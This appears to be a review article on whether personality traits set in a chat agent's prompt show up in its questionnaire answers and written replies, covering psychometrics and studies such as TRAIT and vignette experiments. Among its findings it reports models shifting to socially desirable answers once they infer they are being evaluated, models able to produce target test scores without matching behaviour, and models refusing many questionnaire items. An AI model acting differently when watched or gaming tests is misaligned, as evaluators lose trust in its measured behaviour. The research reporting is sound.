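# Testing whether prompted personality traits show up in what a chat agent says

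## Prompted personality and how psychologists test for a trait

A chat agent is a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. Most now run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers can give an agent a personality by describing one in its instructions. Companies do this to make a tutor encouraging or a travel adviser lively, and researchers do it to simulate people of different temperaments. To check whether the description worked, they usually have the agent answer a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for humans.

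Suppose a developer tells an agent that it is "extremely talkative". A researcher then asks it to rate the statement "I see myself as someone who is talkative" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and it answers 5. Later, a user writes that their landlord is keeping the deposit and has stopped answering messages. The agent might reply with a line of sympathy and four numbered steps: reread the lease, gather photographs, send a dated letter, and look up the small claims court. Or it might ask what the flat was like, digress about the habits of landlords, and not mention the letter until the fourth paragraph. Both replies are consistent with the questionnaire rating, but only the second would lead most readers to call the agent talkative.

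Here, talkativeness is the prompted trait because the agent's instructions specify it. Each reply to the user is a free-form response, meaning text in the agent's own words. The expressed trait is the level of talkativeness a reader infers from that text.

### How developers prompt a trait

The personality description normally sits in the system prompt, which the developer writes and the user does not usually see. Each time the model replies, it processes this text again, followed by all the messages so far. The prompt does not change the model itself, so one model can serve as any number of agents. Even without a personality in the prompt, the model has a recognisable default style, which tends to be polite and orderly in commercial chat models, and a prompted trait has to be distinguishable from it.

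The description is often written as a list of adjectives. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) started from 70 bipolar adjectives (opposites such as "silent" and "talkative") that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had published in 1992. A specialist in test construction added adjectives for parts of traits that the list didn't cover, bringing the total to 104. Words such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" set the target level, meaning how high or low the prompt puts the trait, on a nine-step scale.

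Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, reused the adjectives but kept only the strongest intensity word. For each of their 500 chatbots, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, they drew five adjectives at random from the high or low end of a single trait and put "extremely" before each one. Each prompt began with the trait and its level, then described the task, and ended by repeating that the trait should guide the agent's questions and responses. One companion for people in distress was told to be extremely kind, honest, trustful, unselfish and moral. Much of that list already describes the default style of a commercial chat model, so a prompt for high agreeableness may require much less change than one for low agreeableness.

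Other developers describe a person in prose, such as someone who rings friends on the way home and cannot bear a silence, and leave the model to infer the trait. Short biographies can also be used to vary the context in which a model answers. Serapio-García and colleagues used 50 for this purpose, with details such as a fondness for mushroom ravioli or a mother who works at a bank. Numerical scores ("extraversion 5 out of 5, agreeableness 2 out of 5") are the most compact method and cover several traits in one line, but the model has to infer how someone who scores a 2 would talk.

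The wording of the prompt affects how much a later questionnaire can show. If the prompt contains the word "talkative", the agent can agree that it is talkative just by matching the word. A portrait that avoids the questionnaire's vocabulary makes this harder.

### The Big Five and how a score comes about

Goldberg's adjectives describe the Big Five traits, which make up the standard model of human personality. The model rests on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that everyday language has words for the most important differences between people. Psychologists collected ratings of people on long lists of such words and applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together. They found five broad groups, which correspond to the five traits. Each trait is a continuum and divides into narrower facets; extraversion, for example, includes gregariousness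 and excitement-seeking. The adjectives in the table come from the list that Serapio-García and colleagues used.

| Trait | Roughly what it covers | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curiosity, imagination, interest in art and ideas | uncreative, uninquisitive | creative, curious |
| Conscientiousness | Order, effort, sense of duty | irresponsible, lazy | responsible, hardworking |
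| Extraversion | Sociability, energy, assertiveness | silent, unenergetic | talkative, energetic |
| Agreeableness | Kindness, trust, cooperation | unaltruistic, uncooperative | altruistic, cooperative |
| Neuroticism | Proneness to worry and distress | easygoing, emotionally stable | anxious, emotionally unstable |

Some psychologists score the last trait in the other direction and call it emotional stability.

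Big Five questionnaires consist mostly of Likert items, which are statements that respondents rate on a graded scale of agreement. The shortest questionnaire Zou and colleagues used has 15 items, three per trait, while the main one Serapio-García and colleagues used has 300.

The score for a trait is normally the average of the answers to its items, after the researcher reverses any item where agreement counts against the trait. For example, an extraversion test might have two items, "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet", each answered from 1 to 5. If an agent answers 5 to the first and 2 to the second, the researcher subtracts the second answer from 6 to get 4, and the extraversion score is (5 + 4) / 2 = 4.5. (On a scale from 1 to *m*, the reversed answer is *m* + 1 minus the original.) Reverse-scored items guard against a habit of agreeing with everything. An agent that answered 5 to both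 items would score (5 + 1) / 2 = 3, the middle of the scale, instead of 5.

### Reliability and validity

A score of 4.5 is useful only if the questionnaire works, and psychologists have standard checks for that. Most of them use the correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to +1 that shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, where 0 means no linear relation.

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. For example, respondents who agree that they are talkative should also tend to disagree that they are quiet. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, approaches 1 as the items of a scale correlate more strongly with each other.

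Convergent validity means that different measures of the same trait agree, as when people who score high on extraversion in a 300-item questionnaire also score high in a 44-item one. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits are not too strongly correlated, so that extraversion scores do not simply rise and fall with agreeableness scores. Serapio-García and colleagues set a numerical threshold for this, requiring the correlation between two measures of the same trait to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average.

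Criterion validity is how closely a test score relates to something outside the test that should go with the trait. In people, for instance, high agreeableness goes with low aggression. The choice of outside measure matters a great deal. Serapio-García and colleagues used 11 other questionnaires, on matters such as aggression, mood and creativity, which the same models filled in. Zou and colleagues used the impression that a human participant had formed of the chatbot after working through a task with it. A model that answers questionnaires coherently could pass the first check and still write to users in its default style. Serapio-García and colleagues recognized this problem and added a test in which models wrote social media posts.

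### Self-report and the view from outside

A self-report is a person's or agent's answers to a questionnaire about themselves. Psychologists also collect informant reports, in which a spouse, friend, colleague or stranger answers the same questions about the person. The equivalent for an agent is an observer rating, in which a person or model that did not write the text scores the trait expressed in it.

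In humans, self-reports and reports by others agree only in part. Zou and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Connolly and others, which found an average correlation of 0.36 across the Big Five. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, pooled a larger body of research and found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.41 for extraversion. Agreement depended heavily on how well the rater knew the person. For extraversion, the correlation was 0.48 with family members and 0.22 with strangers, and for emotional stability it was only 0.08 with strangers. Agreement also depends on the specific quality being rated. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* reports average correlations across Czech, Estonian, Flemish and German samples of 0.56 for assertiveness, which other people can observe, and 0.32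 for openness in one's values.

The user of a chat agent is a stranger who sees only text, which is a poor basis for judging character. Connelly and Ones compared how well strangers agreed with one another when they judged people from different kinds of material. Agreement was lowest for text and electronic messages on every trait except agreeableness, where it was slightly lower for visual cues without sound. For text, agreement ranged from 0.09 for emotional stability to 0.23 for extraversion, though these figures rest on only three or four samples per trait. With both sound and vision, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.48.

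Averaging over several raters helps because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If individual raters' scores correlate at *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For a typical *r* of 0.30, Connelly and Ones report that ten raters are needed to pass 0.80. With the text-only figures, the formula gives 14 raters for extraversion and about 40 for emotional stability.

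These human figures are not directly comparable to figures for agents. Most people are moderate on most traits, which makes them hard to tell apart. If a researcher prompts half the agents to be extremely high on a trait and half to be extremely low, none are meant to be moderate, and that alone tends to raise correlations. A correlation of 0.36 between self-report and observer ratings would therefore be a weaker result for such agents than for people.

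David Funder's realistic accuracy model, which Connelly and Ones use to organise their findings, divides the path from a trait to an observer's correct judgement into four steps, all of which must succeed. The situation must allow the person to do something that expresses the trait (relevance), and the observer must be in a position to perceive it (availability). The observer must then notice the cue (detection) and interpret it correctly (utilisation). An agent that answers a yes-or-no question with one word has had little chance to be talkative, so relevance fails. If it writes six chatty paragraphs about the deposit and the reader attributes the length to thoroughness, the text has expressed the trait but utilisation fails.

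### Why a trait is an average

Relevance raises an older problem, since people also behave differently from one situation to the next. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed the research on this in *Personality and Assessment*. Mischel later recalled that, since a 1920s study of conscientiousness in schoolchildren, researchers had assumed that people would keep their rank order across situations, so the most conscientious child in one setting would also be the most conscientious in another. But he found that behaviour in one situation correlated with behaviour in a different one at no more than about 0.3 to 0.4, and some psychologists concluded that traits did not exist.

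Seymour Epstein answered in 1979 that researchers were wrong to correlate behavior on single occasions. Any one act depends on mood, company and chance, and these influences cancel out in an average. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* credits him with demonstrating, for several kinds of response, that reliability rises as more occasions are averaged. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if single acts correlate at 0.3, the average of 20 such acts should correlate at about 0.9 with the average of 20 others.

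William Fleeson found roughly that figure in daily life. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) describes studies in which participants recorded how extraverted, agreeable and so on their current behaviour was, several times a day for a few weeks. The typical person varied more from occasion to occasion than people differed from one another in their averages. Yet people's averages in one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages in another. More recent data in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* show a more even split, with stable differences between people accounting for 48 per cent of the variation in extraversion and 58 per cent in agreeableness, and the rest lying within persons. In both sets of data, a human trait is the centre of a wide range of behaviour, so even an extravert is often quiet.

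It would be unreasonable to hold an agent to a stricter standard and expect "extremely talkative" to show in every reply. The four numbered steps about the deposit are weak evidence by themselves. A researcher would need to collect many replies to many users and compare them with replies to the same messages from an agent with the opposite prompt. This is easier with agents than with people because an experimenter can start the same agent afresh as often as necessary and change one thing at a time.

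Some researchers doubt that the human concept of a trait applies to LLMs at all. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) lists six features that define a trait in psychology, including stability over time and consistency across situations, and argues that LLMs' answers to personality tests fully satisfy none of them. Part of its evidence is that scores change when someone assigns the model a new personality. That counts against the idea that a model has a fixed personality of its own, but for a prompted trait it is the intended result. A developer who wants a talkative agent claims only that the instruction reliably changes what users read. Stability and consistency still matter to that claim, because the instruction has to keep working after the first reply and outside small talk.

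### Three meanings of "persist"

Whether a prompted trait persists can mean three different things, and an agent may succeed at one and fail at another.

A trait carries over from the questionnaire to the text if agents that rate themselves high on it also write replies that readers rate high on it. Word matching can produce a high self-rating even when the replies don't show the trait. In the study by Zou and colleagues, participants' ratings correlated only weakly with the chatbots' self-ratings for most traits.

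A trait persists across settings if it still shows when the personality in the prompt stays the same but the agent's role or task changes, for example from tutor to complaints clerk. The raw level of the trait may change even when the trait persists, just as people may talk less in a seminar than at a party. The better measure is the high-low gap, the difference in score between agents prompted to be high and agents prompted to be low on the same trait. If a clerk prompted to be talkative says less than a tutor with the same prompted trait, but still far more than a clerk prompted to be quiet, the trait has persisted.

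The remaining sense concerns time within one conversation, from early turns to late ones. A turn is a user's message and the agent's reply. Drift is a change in the expressed trait over turns while the prompt stays the same. Zierahn and colleagues cite studies in which models adapt to the person they are talking to. Drift is easy to confuse with a change of setting. If a user chats about holidays for ten turns and then asks about tax, a drop in talkativeness at turn eleven may come entirely from the tax question. To separate the two, a researcher has to send the agent comparable messages at fixed early and late turns, called checkpoints, and see whether its replies still differ from those of an agent with the opposite prompt.

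## What questionnaires show about a prompted trait and what they miss

Most of the evidence that models take up a prompted trait comes from questionnaires. Serapio-García and colleagues ran the most thorough experiments, testing 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, all from 2024 or earlier. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

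### The case for questionnaires

The researchers used two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI). Each prompt contained a short biography, a rating scale and only one item, so no answer could influence another. Instead of having the model write an answer, the researchers calculated its probability of producing each option, such as "1" or "5", as the next piece of text, and counted the most probable option as the answer. They combined 50 biographies with five wordings of the instruction and five of the rating scale to simulate 1,250 respondents per model.

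Reliability depended most on instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. PaLM 62B, which lacks it, had Cronbach's alphas between −0.55 and 0.67 on the five IPIP-NEO scales. The tuned version of the same size reached 0.84 to 0.96, and GPT-4o reached 0.95 to 0.97. The average correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.90 for both GPT-4o and the largest tuned PaLM model, but roughly zero for three untuned Llama 2 models. GPT-4o's scores also distinguished between traits. Its same-trait correlations exceeded its different-trait correlations by 0.48 on average, above the required 0.40. The difference was only 0.28 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its scores on different traits tended to rise and fall together.

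To test prompted traits, the researchers then added trait adjectives to the biographies at each of the nine target levels and gave the IPIP-NEO to 12 of the models. In 11 of them, the rank correlation between target level and score averaged at least 0.80. The largest PaLM model's median extraversion score rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.98 at the highest, close to the maximum possible gap of 4 points on the 1-to-5 scale. Mistral 7B Instruct, a much smaller model, averaged a gap of only 0.78. In one PaLM variant, openness stayed near 3.00 whichever other trait the prompt targeted.

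Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one. Scores for GPT-4o and the largest PaLM model still moved by at least 2.5 points on average. The smallest PaLM model's agreeableness score went from 2.88 to only 3.52, compared with 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt described agreeableness alone.

These results are hard to explain unless the models use the description. A model has to apply a handful of adjectives to 60 statements per trait, including some like "I am the life of the party" that repeat none of them, and answer differently for "very" and "extremely". A questionnaire is also quick and puts the same questions to every agent. If a model shows a gap of 0.78, a developer has good reason to try another model before reading hundreds of replies.

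*Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether scores depend on how the researcher asks. GPT-3.5 Turbo and three other models, with no personality in the prompt, each took the BFI in 2,500 versions that combined different instructions, item phrasings, languages, option labels and option orders. Across the versions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's trait scores had standard deviations (a measure of spread around the average) of 0.3 to 0.4 points, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. About 3 per cent of the results were outliers, nearly all from Arabic or Chinese versions with numbered options in descending order. The comparison with people makes the model look more consistent than it should, because the human figure reflects differences between individuals, while all 2,500 versions went to a single model. One person who took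 the BFI repeatedly would presumably vary much less than a crowd does.

### Finding the answer in the prompt

A high score doesn't show how the model arrived at it. At the top level of extraversion, the prompt tells the model to match a description that starts with one of the 50 biographies and ends with the adjectives extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive and adventurous, each preceded by "extremely". Suppose the prompt then gives the BFI item "I see myself as someone who is talkative", with options from A (strongly disagree) to E (strongly agree). The shaping experiment used the IPIP-NEO, but Serapio-García and colleagues presented the BFI in this format elsewhere.

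To answer E, the model has to find "talkative" in the description, connect "extremely" with the agreeing end of the scale, and give E a higher probability than the other four letters. At the lowest target level, the description contains "extremely silent", and similar steps lead to A. The score moves from one end of the scale to the other without the model having to be talkative. The tenant whose landlord is keeping the deposit needs a reply of perhaps a few hundred words, and the questionnaire doesn't show what that reply would look like.

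Many items that don't repeat an adjective still paraphrase one. To answer "Don't talk a lot", from a 50-item IPIP questionnaire, a model has to match the item to the adjective and reverse the answer. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), Song, Choi and colleagues measured how much models depend on such cues. They asked seven open models which trait or value each item measured. The models' average F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, was 0.83 on the BFI but only 0.09 on realistic user messages paired with possible replies. The researchers then rewrote the BFI so that its items described behaviour without naming the trait. "Is talkative", for example, became a statement about keeping a conversation going after everyone else has run out of things to say. The trait an item belonged to explained 49 per cent of the variation in item scores across eight models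 before the rewrite and 24 per cent after it, compared with about 9 per cent expected by chance.

This experiment shows that obvious wording makes answers more consistent. It tested models in their default style, so it does not show how much of a prompted agent's score comes from matching words. The effect could well be larger for prompted agents, since the prompt supplies the words to match. Still, 24 per cent is well above chance, which suggests that recognising familiar adjectives is only part of how the models answer.

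### One token, one item at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a questionnaire answer needs just one. *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that requires a single digit with no explanation, so a chatty reply would break the rules of the test. In a free-form response, the trait has to influence hundreds of successive tokens while the model also deals with the user's problem, and at each token the model could slip back into its default style.

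Song and colleagues came closer to measuring this. They used 104 real queries, each with five possible replies that ratings by 681 people had linked to traits and values. For each of eight models, they calculated the probability of each reply and used the results to rank the Big Five traits. The rankings from a long and a short version of the BFI correlated at 0.77 on average, but the ranking from replies correlated with them at only 0.26 and 0.11. Rankings of five traits are noisy, and correlations for individual models ranged from 0.90 to −0.80. Among the human raters, however, questionnaire scores predicted which replies people identified with, so flaws in the replies alone don't explain the weak result for models.

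The same researchers also prompted models with demographic personas, such as an age group or a political leaning, and measured personal values instead of the Big Five. They compared the changes each persona produced with real differences between groups of people, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.60 for a 40-item values questionnaire and −0.03 for the probabilities of replies. A prompt can therefore shift questionnaire answers in a humanlike direction without doing the same to reply probabilities. These results don't show whether the same is true of Big Five adjectives, which describe behaviour far more directly than "aged 80 or over" does. The replies were also ready-made, so the method doesn't test what a model would write by itself.

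Asking each item separately also removes the conversational history that a chat agent would normally have. Serapio-García and colleagues did this to keep the order of the items from affecting the scores. In 2025 Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, in *CAPE*, called this the "Disney World test", an artificial setting in which nothing said earlier matters. They added conversational history for seven models and found that it made answers more consistent. When Tosato and colleagues left earlier questions and answers in view, their four models with at least 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) became more consistent, but smaller ones became much less consistent. The history in that experiment was itself a questionnaire, so an agent that had just answered "5" to "is talkative" could copy its own answer. That is easier than staying consistent over twenty turns with a user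 who wants something done.

### Wording, order and format

Scores can also change when the researcher alters something unrelated to personality. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) reported that three prompts with the same meaning gave one model significantly different scores. It also tested the effect of reversing the order of the options, which is not supposed to change human results. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models, most of them small, and found that reversing the options changed 62 per cent of the answers to the BFI, while paraphrasing the items changed 23 per cent.

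More recently, Tosato and colleagues gave more than two dozen models the BFI and a questionnaire on socially hostile traits, shuffling the questions into 250 orders with the randomness in the models' output turned off. Even in models with over 400 billion parameters, answers to individual questions had standard deviations above 0.3 points. Reasoning step by step before answering generally increased the variation in an experiment that included two Claude models from 2025, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Variation also fell when the prompt described a Buddhist monk and rose when it described a person with schizophrenia.

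This result conflicts less with that of Huang and colleagues than it seems to. Both groups found variation of around 0.3 points, though one measured it for whole traits and the other for single questions. Huang and colleagues considered it low compared with differences between people, while Tosato and colleagues considered it substantial because they had safety-critical uses in mind. For a prompted trait, the natural comparison is with the high-low gap of 3.9 points, which is too large for this variation to obscure. But nine levels spread over that gap are only about half a point apart, so it would be easy to mistake "very talkative" for "extremely talkative" in a single run.

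Format also affects the results of persona prompts outside personality testing. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports that when models answer multiple-choice questions while playing a persona, their answers vary so much with the prompt and settings that researchers can reach entirely different conclusions about the same persona. The answers varied most in mathematics.

### The pull of desirable answers

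Commercial chat models tend to describe themselves as agreeable, conscientious and calm. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites research in which several families of models gave more socially desirable answers once they could infer that someone was evaluating them. A maximum agreeableness score from an agent prompted to be highly agreeable is therefore weaker evidence that the prompt worked than a low score from an agent prompted to be disagreeable.

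*Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting* (Kao and Volkova, 2026) examined high and low prompts item by item. Kao and Volkova told six small models, most of them from 2024, that they had high or low levels of one trait, without listing any adjectives, and ran a 50-item questionnaire 100 times in each condition. They counted an answer as a failure if it was at the midpoint or on the wrong side of it. When prompted to be high in agreeableness, five of the six models averaged at least 4.77 on that trait. The table shows the results for prompts asking for low agreeableness, where a perfect score is 1.

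| Model | Trait score | Item with most failures | Runs that failed on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.21 | Insult people | 1% |
| Gemma 2 | 1.33 | Insult people | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.83 | Am not really interested in others | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 2.14 | Insult people | 95% |
| Mistral NeMo | 2.16 | Insult people | 77% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.39 | Insult people | 99% |

When told to be disagreeable, Gemma 2 never clearly agreed that it insults people, even though its average of 1.33 was close to a perfect 1. Nine perfect answers and a 4.3 on the tenth would produce that average. A developer who wanted a rude character for a training exercise would learn more from that one failure than from the trait score. Claude 3 Haiku, also told to be disagreeable, failed more broadly and scored on the agreeable side of the scale.

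Kao and Volkova attribute the failures largely to a preference for socially desirable answers, but that explains only some of them. It fits the result for Claude 3 Haiku, which described itself as relaxed in 93 per cent of runs when prompted for high neuroticism. It does not fit the results for the three models that failed to deny worrying about things in 42 to 51 per cent of runs when prompted for low neuroticism, because calmness is the desirable answer. Some items are also debatable. All six models failed on at least one low-openness item about understanding or vocabulary, but a person can dislike new experiences and still have a rich vocabulary.

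When prompted to be highly agreeable, Llama 3.2 failed in 83 per cent of runs on "Feel little concern for others". It also had trouble with "Don't talk a lot" and "Leave my belongings around" when prompted to be high in other traits. All three items are reverse-scored, which suggests that the model tends to agree with statements or mishandles the reversal. *ActTraitBench* (2026) discusses earlier evidence that models often agree with contradictory statements, and warns that this can make Cronbach's alpha misleading.

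### Questionnaires in the training data

Popular questionnaires and their scoring rules are all over the internet, so models have probably read them. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the BFI and three other questionnaires. When the researchers blanked out the key word of an item, GPT-5 restored it 79 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 39 per cent. The models were also very good at naming the dimension an item measures, with an average F1 of 0.94.

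Han and colleagues then gave the models an item and a target score and asked for the response that would produce that score. GPT-5 missed by 0.10 points on average, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73. A trait prompt calls for a similar skill. If "extremely talkative" works as a request for a score of 5, a capable model can produce that score regardless of how talkative its replies are.

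Memorisation accounts for only part of this, since a model can tell that "is talkative" concerns extraversion without remembering the BFI. When Han and colleagues asked models for items by questionnaire name and number, the average model's attempts resembled the originals about as closely as a plain definition of the trait would. GPT-5 did considerably better, so recall may be a bigger problem in newer models. In older tests by Huang and colleagues, rephrasing the items made no obvious difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores. For a prompted trait, the source of the knowledge matters less, because a model that understands the scale well enough can hit the target score whether or not it has memorised the items.

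### TRAIT: putting the items into situations

Questionnaire items also describe no situation, so there is nobody to help and no task that might compete with the trait. Lee and colleagues built a test called TRAIT to correct this. They had GPT-4 expand 71 items from the BFI and a questionnaire on manipulative and callous traits into 1,600 descriptions of more specific behaviour. They matched each description with everyday situations from a large database of common-sense knowledge, and GPT-4 turned these into 8,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question has two options typical of someone high on the trait and two typical of someone low on it.

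One of their examples starts from the item "I'm outgoing and sociable". GPT-4 narrowed it to a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones, then wrote about a user who walks to clear their mind, finds that inviting friends spoils the peace, and asks what to do. The high-extraversion options are to keep the walks social or to invite a new friend to a mindfulness class. The low-extraversion options are to walk alone or take up a quiet hobby.

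Two psychologists could tell TRAIT's high options from its low ones with 97.5 per cent accuracy in a sample of 200 items, so the options do represent the trait. Reversing the option order changed 34 per cent of answers on TRAIT, compared with 62 per cent on the BFI. When models could answer freely, they refused 3 per cent of TRAIT questions and 54 per cent of BFI items. Serapio-García and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the permitted options, so a model that would have refused a question still received a score.

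Prompts also moved scores in the intended direction more often on TRAIT than on the BFI, in 77.5 per cent of cases against 45 per cent. Low conscientiousness was still hard to produce, which fits the pull towards desirable answers. Answers also varied with the situation, which a general self-rating would have hidden. Lee and colleagues wrote five scenarios for each description of behaviour, and for extraversion the models gave the same kind of answer to all five only 14 per cent of the time.

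But the model still picks one letter from a list, and TRAIT was no more robust to paraphrasing than the BFI. The options describe high and low responses, so the model doesn't have to write one itself. The walking example also measures which advice the agent prefers rather than how extraverted it sounds. An extremely talkative agent could write several cheerful paragraphs telling the user to walk alone, and TRAIT would score it low on extraversion, although most readers of the reply would disagree.

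### Whether the Big Five apply to models at all

A more basic objection is that a Big Five score does not measure a trait in a language model, however carefully the researcher collects it. Zierahn and colleagues argue that some items, such as one about leaving belongings around, make no sense for a program. They also point out that most models have similar, socially desirable profiles, whereas traits are supposed to capture how individuals differ. They cite work showing that the questionnaires lack measurement invariance between people and models, which means they don't measure the same thing in the same way in both groups. A 4.5 from a model may therefore not mean the same thing as a 4.5 from a person. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) also found volatile scores when the same models took a test repeatedly, and concluded that human scales are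 incompatible with models.

Some of these objections have partial answers. Tosato and colleagues rewrote the BFI for models, replacing "is depressed, blue" with "focuses on negative aspects", and the answers varied as much as before, so badly fitting items cannot be the main cause of the instability. Serapio-García and colleagues examined the structure of the answers with an exploratory factor analysis. Over 72 per cent of the IPIP-NEO items grouped with the expected trait in GPT-4o and the largest PaLM model, compared with below 45 per cent in two weaker models. They treat this analysis with caution because their simulated respondents were systematic combinations of the same 50 biographies, not independent individuals.

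The stronger reply is that a score can be useful without measuring a trait in the human sense. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, an announcement of the journal version by St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García presents the method as a way to check an evaluation and test how well it predicts behaviour. Zierahn and colleagues partly agree that personality tests might be a practical tool, with a standard vocabulary for describing how models interact with people, if researchers test the scores' validity rather than assume it.

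On that reading, much of the dispute over the word "trait" doesn't matter to a developer, who still needs to know whether the scores predict what agents write. More questionnaires can't show this, because a model can match words or aim for a target score on those too. The evidence has to come from text, such as the social media posts that Serapio-García and colleagues had four of their models write.

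## Single written responses and the judges that score them

The simplest test of an expressed trait is to have the agent write one piece of text and have a reader or a program score it. Serapio-García and colleagues did this with social media posts.

### Status updates written to order

The researchers took the 2,250 prompts from their shaping experiment (50 biographies, each combined with nine target levels of each of five traits) and replaced the questionnaire item with a request for a list of Facebook status updates on topics such as work, family, romantic life and television. They gave these prompts to four models from 2024 or earlier: the largest PaLM model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o. They aimed for 100 updates per prompt from the PaLM model and 500 from each of the others, which would give 1.125 million posts for each of those three.

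Apply Magic Sauce, a program that predicts personality from text, scored the posts. Its developers trained it on human status updates that were never public, so the models are unlikely to have seen them. Its scores for human writers correlate moderately with those writers' questionnaire results.

The scores followed the target levels closely. The average rank correlation across the five traits ranged from 0.68 for the PaLM model to 0.82 for GPT-4o. For individual traits, the lowest correlation was 0.47, for openness in the PaLM model, and the highest was 0.89, for agreeableness in GPT-4o. Questionnaire scores also predicted post scores, with an average correlation of 0.67 across models, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

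This is good evidence that a prompted trait can carry over from a questionnaire to text. But the comparison with people favors the models, because the models' target levels ran from one extreme to the other and each score drew on up to 500 posts, which averages out much of the random variation.

The request itself also accounted for much of the result. It required every update to "reflect the person's character and description", and the psychometricians on the team helped choose topics that would let personality show. A model that complies has shown that it can write in character when asked. The tenant whose landlord is keeping the deposit doesn't ask for personality, and a reply without any could still answer the question.

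The published samples, which the researchers picked for their extreme scores, are blunt. At the lowest level of conscientiousness, the PaLM model wrote as someone who wakes from a four-hour nap, plays video games all day and needs a job. At the lowest level of agreeableness, it wrote repeatedly that it hated people. Some samples would also fit a different trait. The low-extraversion writer hopes to get out of a party because of the crowd, but also mentions anxiety and medication for depression, which suggest neuroticism. The low-neuroticism writer is a contented 32-year-old who lives with his parents and does nothing around the house, and many readers would read him as low in conscientiousness. The correlations compare each target level with the score for the same trait, so they don't show how much the scores for other traits changed with it.

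### Stories and scenarios

Other researchers have asked for longer and more personal texts. *PersonaLLM* (2023) used word counts to analyze what prompted GPT models wrote. *LLM Agents in Interaction* (2024) had agents write an 800-word personal story and checked whether the vocabulary matched the prompted personality. *Personality Vector* (2025) asked models for 300 words about themselves. None of these tasks names a trait, but all of them make the writer the subject. An agent prompted to be extraverted can therefore choose to write about a party, which it can't do when a user asks about tenancy law.

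*Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) gives the most impressive result with this kind of task. A model turned real people's personality profiles into extended life stories, and a separate model recovered the original scores from the stories alone, almost as accurately as retesting the people would have done. A written text can therefore carry a detailed profile, not just one exaggerated trait. But a life story is about the writer's character throughout, which makes it close to the most favourable task available.

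Vignettes are more targeted, since psychologists write these short scenarios to bring out a particular trait. In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave nine models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, one vignette for each of the Big Five traits. In the agreeableness vignette, a housemate uses leftover paint to repaint your bedroom without asking, and the model has to describe how it would feel and what it would do. Two LLM judges, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, then rated how well the answer matched a description of the trait, from 1 (strongly misaligned) to 5 (strongly aligned). The table shows the average rating across the nine models. For the high condition, GPT-4 wrote a paragraph describing a person with the trait, and for the low condition it wrote one describing the opposite.

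| Trait | No personality prompted | Prompted high | Prompted low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.33 | 4.94 | 1.78 |
| Conscientiousness | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.33 |
| Extraversion | 4.17 | 4.94 | 1.89 |
| Neuroticism | 2.11 | 4.94 | 1.61 |
| Openness | 4.61 | 5.00 | 2.06 |

Neuroticism rose the most under the high prompt, from 2.11 in the default style to 4.94. Conscientiousness could not rise because every model already scored the maximum of 5 without a prompt, so a developer who tested only the high prompt could not tell whether it had worked. Testing a low prompt as well makes the effect measurable, and the overall gap between the high and low prompts was at least 2.67 points for every trait. However, ChatGPT still scored 5.0 when prompted to be low in conscientiousness. The vignette for that trait describes a strange smell and a mist in a corridor, and training to give safe advice may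 keep a model from responding carelessly to a possible chemical leak.

The same experiment complicates the idea that questionnaires exaggerate what a prompt does, because questionnaire scores were sometimes lower than the scores for written answers. With a one-line prompt that only named the trait, the average neuroticism score was 3.24 on the BFI but 4.39 in the vignettes. With no personality prompted, Mixtral 8x7B's self-rated extraversion was 2.14, but its answer about a party full of strangers scored 4.0.

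Each average comes from nine answers, one per model, so a different vignette might have changed it considerably. Some answers also describe the trait outright. In the high-openness sample, the model says the destination appeals to "my wide array of interests", which is close to the phrase "wide interests" in the researchers' definition of openness. Matching words from the prompt can raise a score in free-form text too.

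### Questionnaires and interviews with open answers

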